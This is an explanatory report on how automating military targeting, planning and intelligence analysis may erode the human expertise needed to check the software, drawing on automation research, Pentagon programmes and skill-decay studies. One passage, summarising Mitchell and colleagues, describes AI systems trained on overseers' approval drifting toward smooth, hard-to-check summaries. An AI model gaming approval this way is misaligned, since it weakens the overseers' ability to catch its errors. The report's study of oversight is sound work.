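# Loss of the human expertise needed to oversee automated military and strategic functions

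## What must people know to check an automated military system?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use software to gather and sort intelligence, identify possible targets and draft plans, and they rely on people to catch its mistakes. That takes expertise, which most experts gained by doing the work that the software now does, so automation may shrink the supply of people able to check it. Psychologists raised this worry about process plants and aircraft in the early 1980s, and it now applies to military headquarters. The software is usually a decision-support system, which means it leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees. Current ones learn patterns from large volumes of data.

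When an automated system nominates a building as an enemy command post, an officer has to approve or reject it. Someone has to be able to tell a military antenna from a civilian one in the imagery, and notice if the building lacks something a command post would normally have. They also have to know how old the data are and where they came from. A photograph taken three weeks ago doesn't show who uses the building now, and two reports that trace back to the same informant don't corroborate each other.

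The officer also needs some idea of how the software fails. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that AI systems are especially prone to failure when opponents try to deceive them or tamper with their data, as they normally do in war. Testing before use is of limited help. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that formal methods and simulations can assess these systems only in part.

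People checking an automated system also need time and the power to refuse its recommendations. When people develop targets by hand, they work in stages. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016) sets out basic, intermediate and advanced development for each of five types of target, and defines a time frame even for expedited vetting. A system that nominates buildings faster than people can vet them puts pressure on them to rush or skip these stages. Human Rights Watch holds that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping legal precautions. The ICRC places the duty to judge an attack's lawfulness on the people who plan, decide on or carry it out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, defines the capacity to intervene as having enough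 understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to take it.

Verification capacity is the ability of an organisation's people to detect a specified kind of error without the automated aid they normally use. The kind of error must be specified because a team that reliably catches wrong coordinates may still miss stale data. Unaided performance is narrower, covering only how well a person does a task without the aid. It is easier to measure, and studies often report it as a stand-in for verification capacity, but the two can differ. For example, an analyst skilled at finding vehicles in a photograph may still accept a plausible label that a machine has put on the wrong vehicle.

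### Who does the checking

The officer in the example works with others. In an American division, which has ten thousand soldiers or more, the commander's staff is divided into numbered sections, including 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for supply and 5 for plans. Each section keeps a running estimate, which is a continuously updated assessment of its area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), written by three Army majors and a civilian analyst from their experience training such staffs, an estimate should include facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units, enemy activity, civilian considerations and, above all, conclusions with their risks. Planners use the estimates to prepare several alternative plans, called courses of action, from which the commander chooses. The foreword to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's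 *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) ties a unit's success directly to how well its staff can carry out this process.

The training article criticizes staffs for burying commanders in raw data. In its example, two, four and three are the facts and nine is the conclusion. The commander wants the nine, but the staff must be able to produce the two, four and three when asked, so that others can verify the result. A section that gets its nine from software must also be able to produce the facts behind it, which is roughly what checking means in a headquarters.

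Intelligence agencies divide their work between gathering information and interpreting it. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. The CIA says its Directorate of Operations secretly collects intelligence from human sources, while its Directorate of Analysis works on material from all sources. Analysts combine agent reports, satellite photography, foreign media and sensor data, which are often incomplete and sometimes contradict each other. The CIA's *Directorate of Analysis* describes specialised training in analytic method, after which many officers develop deep knowledge of one region or topic. Schooling, junior posts and supervised work form a training pipeline. Among other things, it gives analysts tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by doing a task and cannot fully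 write down, such as a sense that a foreign ministry's statement reads oddly.

Both arrangements spread the checking over many people. The approving officer doesn't need to be an imagery analyst if there is one nearby to ask. When software takes over that analyst's work, the officer loses a colleague who could have objected, and an assessment of the officer's own abilities would not detect the loss.

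### Deference, a lost picture, and missing competence

If the building is in fact a clinic and the officer approves it as a target, the record shows only the approval, but the mistake could have had quite different causes.

The officer may have known enough to spot the error but gone along with the machine. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that included West Point cadets, treats it as a prominent concern in both civilian and military settings. Or the officer may be a capable analyst who had not been following the situation and so did not know that the enemy unit had left the district two days before. Human-factors researchers call this a lack of situation awareness. Or the officer may lack the competence to tell a clinic from a command post, even with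 full knowledge of the situation and no machine to rely on.

One way to separate these cases is to give the officer the same material again, without the recommendation and with an afternoon to study it. An officer who deferred to the system will probably find the error. One who had lost track of the situation will find it after a briefing, and one who lacks the competence will not find it without training and practice. Loss of expertise produces this last failure, which also makes deference more likely because a person who cannot judge an output has little choice but to accept it. A study that finds automation bias may therefore be partly measuring a lack of competence.

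### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of how automation causes these failures is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which covers industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The paper defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony more bluntly as a solution that increases the problem.

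The argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and, when something goes wrong, takes over or calls someone more experienced. This arrangement is called supervisory control. Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles work this way when the system runs in its automatic mode.

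Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which decays without practice. Bainbridge describes a formerly experienced operator who has to control a process by hand after a long time watching a machine do it. The operator overcorrects, the process swings back and forth around its target, and it becomes hard to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or the operator is controlling it badly. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

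Knowledge, like manual skill, depends on practice. People recall what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge's most important conclusion for training is that former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the day, which were "riding on their skills", and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

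Bainbridge distinguishes this long-term knowledge from "working storage", the operator's sense of what the process is doing now and is about to do. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. An operator who must intervene suddenly does not have that time. The same distinction separates the officer who had lost track of the situation from the officer who lacked competence.

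Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody must notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that operators must confirm that the computer decides well, when it was installed because it decides better than they do. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The computer works too fast, and weighs too many factors, for anyone to follow its rules in real time, so operators can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear on what grounds they can do so.

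The paper ends with the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most investment in training, because operators no longer get any practice in their daily work. Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, which in current terms is a practice floor (a rule that people must do a minimum amount of the work themselves to stay qualified). The alternative is simulator training, but Bainbridge warns that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

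This argument rests on reasoning and scattered studies, and Bainbridge reports the point about later generations of operators only as "some concern". Some of it applies poorly to a headquarters, because the vigilance experiments tested people who saw few events, whereas an officer with a queue of nominated targets has too many.

### The 2026 restatement

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss the oversight of AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one. Testing before release cannot cover everything an agent might do, because nobody can list all its possible actions in advance, and reviewing the final output misses errors made on the way. Someone therefore has to supervise the agent while it runs. That person must judge each step as an expert in the task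 would, keep the whole plan in mind, and read a stream of reasoning, tool use and results that arrives faster than anyone can take it in. Users respond by approving requests without much attention.

The paper treats over-trust, lost situation awareness and eroded skills as separate harms, and summarizes them as "oversight degrades the overseer". It also takes up Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators, since people who learn a task with an agent at hand may never develop the foundations they need to judge the agent's work. Even experts rely too heavily on agents when working just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an unfamiliar language.

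Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval. If tired or unskilled overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can push the system towards confident, skimmable summaries that are even harder to check. This feedback loop had no counterpart in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as possible but do not claim to have observed it.

They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents differ because they take actions for the user to authorise, rather than returning results for the user to evaluate. They concede that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that reading an explanation critically requires the same abilities that are declining. Another objection is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, to which they reply that safety frameworks and regulations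 require it now.

The slogan is somewhat stronger than the evidence for it. The paper is a position paper, and its evidence comes largely from civilians who write, program or practise medicine with automated help. Those people lost practice because they stopped doing the work, and the paper concentrates on users who are also the overseers. An approving officer who never read imagery has no such skill to lose. The argument applies more strongly to analysts whose work the machine has taken over and who now review its output. Whether it holds for them could be tested, for instance with seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted in the work to see whether the checkers find them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method.

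### Checking an identification and checking a plan

The task Bainbridge called impossible is easier for some outputs than for others. An officer cannot retrace how a model labelled a shape as a tank, but can check the label by looking at the shape, asking for another photograph or sending a drone. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College commentary, that people can in principle verify the identification of a vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong, but cannot verify a plan or a forecast of enemy intentions in advance. They may still disagree about it afterwards, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have relied on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have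 no such answer.

A second photograph can show whether the system has correctly identified the position and shape of a building it nominates as a target. The building's use as a command post is an inference about what people do inside, and a strike may destroy the evidence needed to check it.

Plans contain checkable parts too. A logistician can work out whether the fuel will last, and an engineer whether the bridge will bear the vehicles. No one can check the choice of what matters most this way. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, describes using large language models for campaign planning at US Forces Japan, the American headquarters there. The models kept producing tidy, defensible accounts of the command's mission, but each failed in a different place, usually by favouring one of the command's roles at the expense of another. The planners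 found the flaws by comparing the drafts with what they knew of the command's duties, and eventually advised the commander to stop looking for a single account. Denzel worries about staffs that stop at the first plausible draft, and calls the willingness to say no the scarcest resource in a headquarters.

Checking a plan means testing its assumptions, noticing what it leaves out and recognizing which choice is built into it without being stated. This probably takes more experience than checking an identification, and that experience is harder to build. If Bainbridge is right that such knowledge grows only through use and feedback, planners start at a disadvantage, because feedback on plans is rare, late and open to dispute. A force could lose much of its ability to judge plans before any test score fell.

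### Two routes of loss

An organisation can lose competence in two ways. Deskilling happens when workers lose skills they once had because a machine now does the work that exercised them, as with Bainbridge's rusty operator. Never-skilling happens when beginners never acquire a skill because a machine does the work through which people used to learn it, as with the later generations of operators.

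Deskilling can be confined to one narrow skill. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes how the skill people always delegate first may decline while the skills around it remain intact. The paper acknowledges that it has no sure remedy, partly because the system that relieves a decision-maker of the most work is often the one that should have priority. It suggests that attention to character and self-reflection may lead people to notice their own decline, and that humanistic skills may grow as technical ones fade. Self-awareness might prompt an officer to ask for help with an image, but it will not give the officer the skill to interpret it.

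The two routes also differ in how soon the loss is noticed. A deskilled analyst can compare their present performance with their past performance, and may recover with practice. Someone who never learned the work has no earlier performance to compare with, so they lack that warning. The organisation does not notice at once either, because its senior staff learned the work before automation and can still catch the errors until they retire.

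## Which analytic and planning work is being handed to machines?

Both kinds of loss begin when a machine takes over a task that people used to practise, so the extent of the loss depends largely on which tasks are handed over. By late 2026 American forces and intelligence agencies were using AI to search imagery for targets, translate intercepted speech, summarise foreign media and draft options for commanders. People still approve the results of most of this work. Ordinary staff work at the Pentagon has changed less than the number of people with access to AI would suggest, and there is little evidence so far that anyone has cut analysts' or planners' posts because software now does their work.

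### Searching for targets

The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the software company Palantir, grew out of a team that the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps then shaped the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

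Targeting staffs look for possible targets, identify and locate them, discard unlawful or invalid ones, rank the rest, assign each to a unit that can fire on it, and assess the damage afterwards. Without Maven, they do most of this by hand. Lawfare recounts how Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who later ran Maven, worked in Afghanistan a few months after the September 2001 attacks. He had the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and the links between people in PowerPoint diagrams.

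Maven's algorithms take over much of the work of searching images from satellites and other sensors, and highlight some for an analyst to review. When the analyst nominates a target, the software sends the nomination to the officer who chooses targets, then to the firing unit, and then back to the analysts who examine the damage.

A force loses little if its staff forget how to forward a request by hand. It loses more if analysts stop searching imagery themselves, since they probably learn what a command post looks like partly by going through many pictures that don't contain one. An analyst who reviews only the images highlighted by software can reject a false alarm, but will never see a target that the software missed.

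Soldiers using Maven told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve it. These soldiers were able to verify the system's performance, but they were also helping to build it and could consult its engineers. Most people who use Maven today had no part in developing it.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Much of the growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. These figures don't show how many users rely on the software to search imagery rather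 than to view its map of friendly forces.

In Iran, the software did more than search. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Ranking targets is closer to planning than to identification, because it depends on what the commander is trying to achieve.

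Maven is also replacing other analysis systems. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to make it a formal "program of record", and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports Stanley's remark that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems. An analyst who doubts what Maven shows therefore has fewer other tools to compare it with.

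Less is public about other countries. *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Milley and Schmidt, 2024) describes AI models that help Ukraine predict where to strike, and drones that use AI to identify possible targets. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites April 2024 reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on Israel's use of AI in targeting. These accounts describe battlefield use and include little about what analysts in either country did before these systems were introduced or have stopped doing since.

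### Drafting options and documents

The Pentagon launched Agent Network for headquarters staff on 25 June 2026. MeriTalk describes it as a network of human-supervised AI agents that support operational planning, "predictive targeting" and decision-making. The Pentagon's digital and AI office runs it with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the announcement quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026). The Pentagon says the network does not select targets autonomously.

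A staff section does much the same when it keeps a running estimate, as do planners when they turn several estimates into courses of action. If Agent Network works as described, people will still choose, but software will have selected the options they see. A commander can easily reject a bad option, but only someone who could have thought of a better one would notice that it was missing.

It is unclear how far this has gone. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office says the project covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). In the same description, the office refers to "development and experimentation", which suggests that the programme is still being built and staffs do not yet depend on it.

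GenAI.mil has spread much further, but it is harder to say what work it has taken over. The platform gives civilians, contractors and military personnel at the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) access to commercial language models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, 2025) states that the aim was an "AI-first" workforce. The platform had 1.5 million users within six months, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two more models were added on 31 August.

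The platform's users might include a logistics officer drafting a supply estimate and a clerk tidying up an email, but only the officer has given up practice that matters for checking a plan.

Two other projects show where the department may go next. One is a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification, or deciding which information must stay secret. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the memo behind it blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". The other is at Army Cyber Command, where a task force has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, including network analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The team is still a plan, but it would replace whole jobs as well as individual tasks.

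### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have mainly automated the early steps of their work, where data are plentiful and results are easy to measure. A commentary in The Cipher Brief gives several examples. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, so analysts can concentrate on a small part of the millions of messages it collects. The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises foreign media and other open sources, and analysts can question it through a chatbot. Imagery agencies increasingly use software to review video that people once had to watch.

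All three take over reading, listening or watching that used to fill an analyst's day. That work gave analysts their sense of what was normal, though much of the time was surely wasted. A summary can easily leave out an odd phrase that a practised reader would have noticed, and an analyst who has read mostly summaries may not see that the phrase is odd even in the original.

The CIA's AI "co-worker" is still largely a plan. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects analysts to work with AI every day within the next few years, using it to help draft reports, find patterns in large datasets, test conclusions and spot threats. Analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI produces. Ellis's questions include how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves and how to tell it apart from human judgement.

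According to the commentary, some AI-generated products now reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". The claim appears in a passage on imagery intelligence, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's field, but the commentary names no product and gives no numbers. If the claim is right, the agencies concerned have automated part of the checking as well as the analysis, and their staff's expertise makes little difference to those products.

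Elsewhere, people are still the slow part of the process. An analyst may receive a machine-generated correlation in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, someone to validate the sources and a manager to approve the report. The commentary treats this delay as a problem for leaders to fix by redesigning the process, but people also use some of that time to find mistakes.

### The Nellis trial

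The best-known evidence that AI can do planners' work comes from a US Air Force trial in September 2025, the third in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). A squadron from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada held it at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas, which made it easier for allies to take part, though accounts usually place it at the base itself. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's own account of the trial.

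Six industry teams and one from the squadron brought software and worked with American, British and Canadian operators to produce courses of action for an air battle. A bomber, for example, might approach its target by several routes, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and attacks on enemy air defences. The software had to combine these into plans that took account of fuel, timing, geography and the mix of forces.

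The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of those from the best tool counted as viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans passed. The Air Force also describes the software as "up to 90%" faster than traditional methods, slightly less than the cut from 19 minutes to under one implies. Henley describes these as initial results.

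The comparison sets the best tool against typical human performance, but Henley gives no average for the seven teams. Henley also omits the number of problems, the judges' identities, and any score for people working with the software, which is how the Air Force intends to use it. Richards and Arrington (2026) add in *The Machine Staff* that the trial was a two-week sprint, and that the winning tool's vendor had standardised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software was given the problem. A staff in a war has to do that preparation itself, with reports that are late or contradict each other. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand.

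An earlier trial in the series suggests how much such scores depend on the task and the engineering. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, but were only as accurate as people. In one case, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

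First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators in the later trial, said that some of the outputs "were about 80% solutions" that gave people a good foundation. This is consistent with the figure of 97 percent, because a workable plan can still need an experienced planner to finish it. Richards and Arrington explain viability as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available, which a logistician or an engineer can check. The score doesn't measure whether the plan served the commander's purpose better than another would have.

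Even with these limits, the result casts doubt on relying on people to check plans. If the operators' own plans failed about half the time, they might not have been able to pick out the 3 percent of machine plans that failed. Finding a flaw in a finished plan is often easier than writing a good one, so they might still have managed it. The Air Force could have tested this by planting flawed plans among the good ones, but Henley reports no such test. According to Henley, the operators began the trial sceptical and came to trust the tools.

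### Assisted work and abolished posts

A planner who uses software to draft plans keeps the job and may get better at it. Eliminating the post removes a colleague who might have objected to a plan and a position in which a junior officer could have learned the work.

Probasco's 2024 study suggests that Maven might greatly reduce the number of people needed for targeting. Using the software, the 18th Airborne Corps showed that it could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people. The earlier cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history, had more than 2,000 staff.

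But the corps achieved this in exercises, and the Iraq cell did so in a war. The figure of 2,000 also seems to include everyone whose work supported the cell, whereas the figure of 20 counts only the cell itself. Maven's users still depend on people elsewhere who run satellites, label data and maintain the algorithms. The comparison is good evidence that a small team can now process targets at a pace that once required a far larger organisation. It does not show that the other 1,980 people have become unnecessary, or that 20 people can check as much as 2,000 could.

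Army leaders hope eventually to make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. In that time, someone might be able to confirm the outline of a building but could hardly find out who has been using it.

Some officers and scholars want smaller staffs. One advocate, who ran experiments with language models at Marine Corps University, argued in Defense One (2025) that such efforts "point to the end of traditional staff roles". Richards and Arrington favour smaller and more expert headquarters, partly because these would be easier to disperse and hide. They would mainly cut staff who combine intelligence and maintain running estimates, and keep those who coordinate and answer for the results. They also warn that a small staff may not withstand a broken network link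 or the loss of a section chief. The cuts would also fall on the posts where today's coordinating officers learned to judge estimates, largely by producing them.

Probasco's August 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, examines how the growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and human judgement. Cutting staff too early would put more strain on that judgement. If officials remove posts expecting AI to save money, before anyone has shown that the software can do the work, the remaining staff will have to rely on it whether or not it is ready.

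The Pentagon has been cutting staff, but the recorded reasons mostly predate automation. An Air Force and Space Force budget proposal includes large civilian reductions attributed to savings from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *$2.3B in DOGE Cuts Buried in Air and Space Force Budget Proposal* lists cuts equivalent to 2,150 full-time jobs in base support, about a quarter of the full-time civilians in cyberspace activities, and about one in five of those in enlisted recruit training. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was also trying to reduce the number of generals and admirals. *The military may be top-heavy. Don't make things worse with hasty cuts* (Jacobson, 2026) discusses this as a dispute over whether the forces have too many senior officers.

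Politicians wanted smaller military headquarters long before they could cite AI as a reason. On 10 September 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced a 15 percent cut in headquarters staffs to remove layers of bureaucracy and save money. He quietly dropped the plan within days as a new war began. War on the Rocks' *The Next Task Force Smith* cites this episode as a warning about a law for fiscal year 2016 that required 25 percent savings in headquarters funding. According to a separate War on the Rocks article, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a 20 percent cut in 2013 without considering how much work each staff had to do.

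Officials who already want to cut staff have reason to welcome a promise that software will do the work. It would be hard to prove that such a promise caused a cut, because they might have made the same cut anyway. The capacity to verify AI output depends less on the motive for the cuts than on which posts are lost. A force that loses a quarter of its civilian cyber staff to budget cuts has fewer people to check an AI system's analysis of a network, even if nobody mentioned AI when making those cuts.

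Work at the Pentagon has changed less than people hope or fear. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) describes how action officers, who handle the staff's daily business, still make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices, essentially as they did in 1996 or 1956. Canter is a civilian planner there who has also served in the White House and the intelligence community. This is one insider's account rather than a survey, and it covers a Washington bureaucracy, not a wartime targeting cell. Still, it suggests that GenAI.mil's count of 1.5 million users does not by itself show that work has been handed to machines, since people can use a chatbot every day without any change in who does what.

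Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, likewise finds eight bottlenecks to the rapid change the Pentagon has called for. Canter points to one that directly affects intelligence and war planning. Classified networks are cut off from outside systems and built in different ways, so unclassified work will probably be automated first.

Canter wants more staff work automated but considers analysis the riskiest step to automate, because a staff that hands over too much of it can no longer explain how it reached its conclusions. A staff task begins with a requirement, which someone assigns to an office. An officer then analyses the problem and produces a paper or plan, and somebody follows it through. Canter would readily let software assign the work, having once received a task that was weeks overdue after several offices had passed it around.

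## Do experienced people lose skills when a machine takes over the work?

Experienced people lose skills they stop using, usually over months rather than days, and evidence from airline pilots and doctors who perform colonoscopies suggests that automation can cause this. But the rate varies widely between skills, and researchers have mostly measured physical ones. Very few have tested intelligence analysts or military planners, so it is hard to say how quickly an analyst who now reviews Maven's output would lose the ability to search imagery without it.

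### How fast unused skills fade

Skill decay is psychologists' term for the decline of a learned skill through lack of practice. To measure it, they test people at the end of training and again after a gap, then divide the fall in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. After a decline of one standard deviation, someone who had been in the middle of the group scores lower than about 84 percent of the group did when training ended.

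Winfred Arthur and three colleagues published the best-known summary of this research in 1998. Their meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many separate studies, found an average skill loss of 0.95 standard deviations across 178 results. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reprints the figures and applies the same method to studies from the same period that tested skills with a physical component, such as shooting or resuscitation. The table shows the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results behind each figure in brackets.

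| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy in physical skills |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

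The 1998 figures don't rise steadily. People seem to have lost more after two weeks than after two months, which can hardly be true of any one skill, so the rows must contain different kinds of task. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. (Three more results, from gaps of under a day, showed no loss and are not in the table.)

The columns differ sharply in the first week, when people lost very little of their physical skill. Tatel concludes that Arthur and colleagues would have found smaller early losses if they had left out tasks that also depend on factual knowledge. Analysts rely heavily on such knowledge. Both columns show losses of a full standard deviation or more after six months without practice, although few studies measured skill after that long.

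Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, who supervised the dissertation, later published a larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. By a similar estimate in the dissertation, someone who finished training ahead of 90 percent of the group would, after nine to twelve months without practice, be only as accurate as someone who had finished ahead of 61 percent.

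Such averages are a poor guide to any particular skill. In Tatel's analysis, the length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the variation between results for accuracy and about 5 percent for speed. Accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on artificial laboratory tasks, but by about 0.05 on real-world ones. People also retained complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because they had put more effort into learning them. Since the real-world tasks were also more complex, Tatel could not tell which of the two features helped people retain the skill. Occasional practice during the gap helped people stay accurate.

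The true losses may be larger than these figures. In 378 of the 1,352 results that Tatel collected, people did better after the gap than before it, even though they had not used the skill in between. Most of these cases involved gaps of a week or less, when the second test may have served as more training. Another likely reason is that people relearn quickly during the test. A golfer who misses the first putt and sinks the next nine still has a good average, but someone giving emergency resuscitation may get only one attempt. Tatel tried to use only the first attempt, but many studies did not report it separately.

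### Which parts of analysis and planning are most at risk

None of these rates applies directly to a headquarters. Tatel counted only skills that people demonstrate through physical action, and excluded anything they could show by talking or answering multiple-choice questions. The listed task closest to staff work is operating a command post's computer system.

Research on types of skill gives mixed evidence about how quickly analysts would lose theirs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which found that people lose cognitive skills, and skills that depend on accuracy, faster than physical ones. Analysts' work is both cognitive and judged on accuracy, so this suggests their skills would fade relatively quickly. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational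 Training*, also links heavier mental demands to greater loss. But it reports only modest losses on complex tasks, so analysts may lose less skill than the first finding suggests.

Other research suggests that people forget facts sooner than they forget how to do something, and that they retain a task better if they perform it with a partner. People also quickly forget fixed sequences of steps. Pilots who don't practise cockpit procedures can forget them to an unsafe degree within weeks, which is one reason they use checklists, but their ability to steer the aircraft hardly changes.

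An analyst's skills therefore probably fade at different speeds. After a year away from a region, an analyst is likely to forget a missile's range, or the menus needed to retrieve a report, well before forgetting how to weigh two conflicting sources. Those early losses are also the easiest to repair, because the analyst can look up the range and ask a colleague about the menus. The ability to notice what is missing from a photograph is much harder to recover this way.

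Through years of real work, usually in a group, planners learn to spot what a plan leaves out, and these conditions help people keep a skill. But this skill is almost entirely mental, and planners rarely find out whether they were right. The retention studies provide little evidence on how long people keep a skill when even regular practice brings so little feedback.

### Soldiers and fighter pilots

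US Army officers have often complained that soldiers quickly forget how to use digital command systems. *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills* (Goodwin, 2006), a research review for the Army, found little data to support this belief. Most of the evidence was leaders' impressions and reports from exercises, and one earlier Army study had questioned the belief.

In *The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills*, Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues (2007) tested how well 54 infantry captains retained their skills on FBCB2, a system that shows friendly and enemy units on a digital map and lets soldiers exchange messages and orders. The captains took a two-day course, carried out 13 tasks on the system, and did nearly identical tasks eight weeks later without having used it in between. The share of tasks they completed without a mistake fell from 72 to 62 percent.

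The captains lost some skills more than others. Many forgot how to create a route or a group of addresses, but almost all of those who could send a plain text message still could. On a written test, 69 percent initially knew the system's limit on message size, but eight weeks later 24 percent did, about what people would score by guessing among the four answers. Their overall score on the written test barely changed, but it started at only 40 percent, which left little room for it to fall.

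This test measured how well people operated the software, not how well they judged what it showed. A captain who forgets how to draw a route on the screen may still see that the route crosses a river with no bridge. Goodwin and colleagues also mention two earlier studies with conflicting results. Users of an Army intelligence analysis system lost little of their skill, while users of an older vehicle-mounted system lost 23 to 52 percent of theirs.

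The captains had only just taken the course, although most had used the system in Iraq or Afghanistan. *Examining Operational Skill Decay* (Holt, Schreiber and colleagues, 2011) studied people with much longer experience, 72 F-16 pilots who had flown the aircraft for an average of 930 hours. The pilots took a test at the end of a week of simulated air combat and another after three or six months back at their normal duties.

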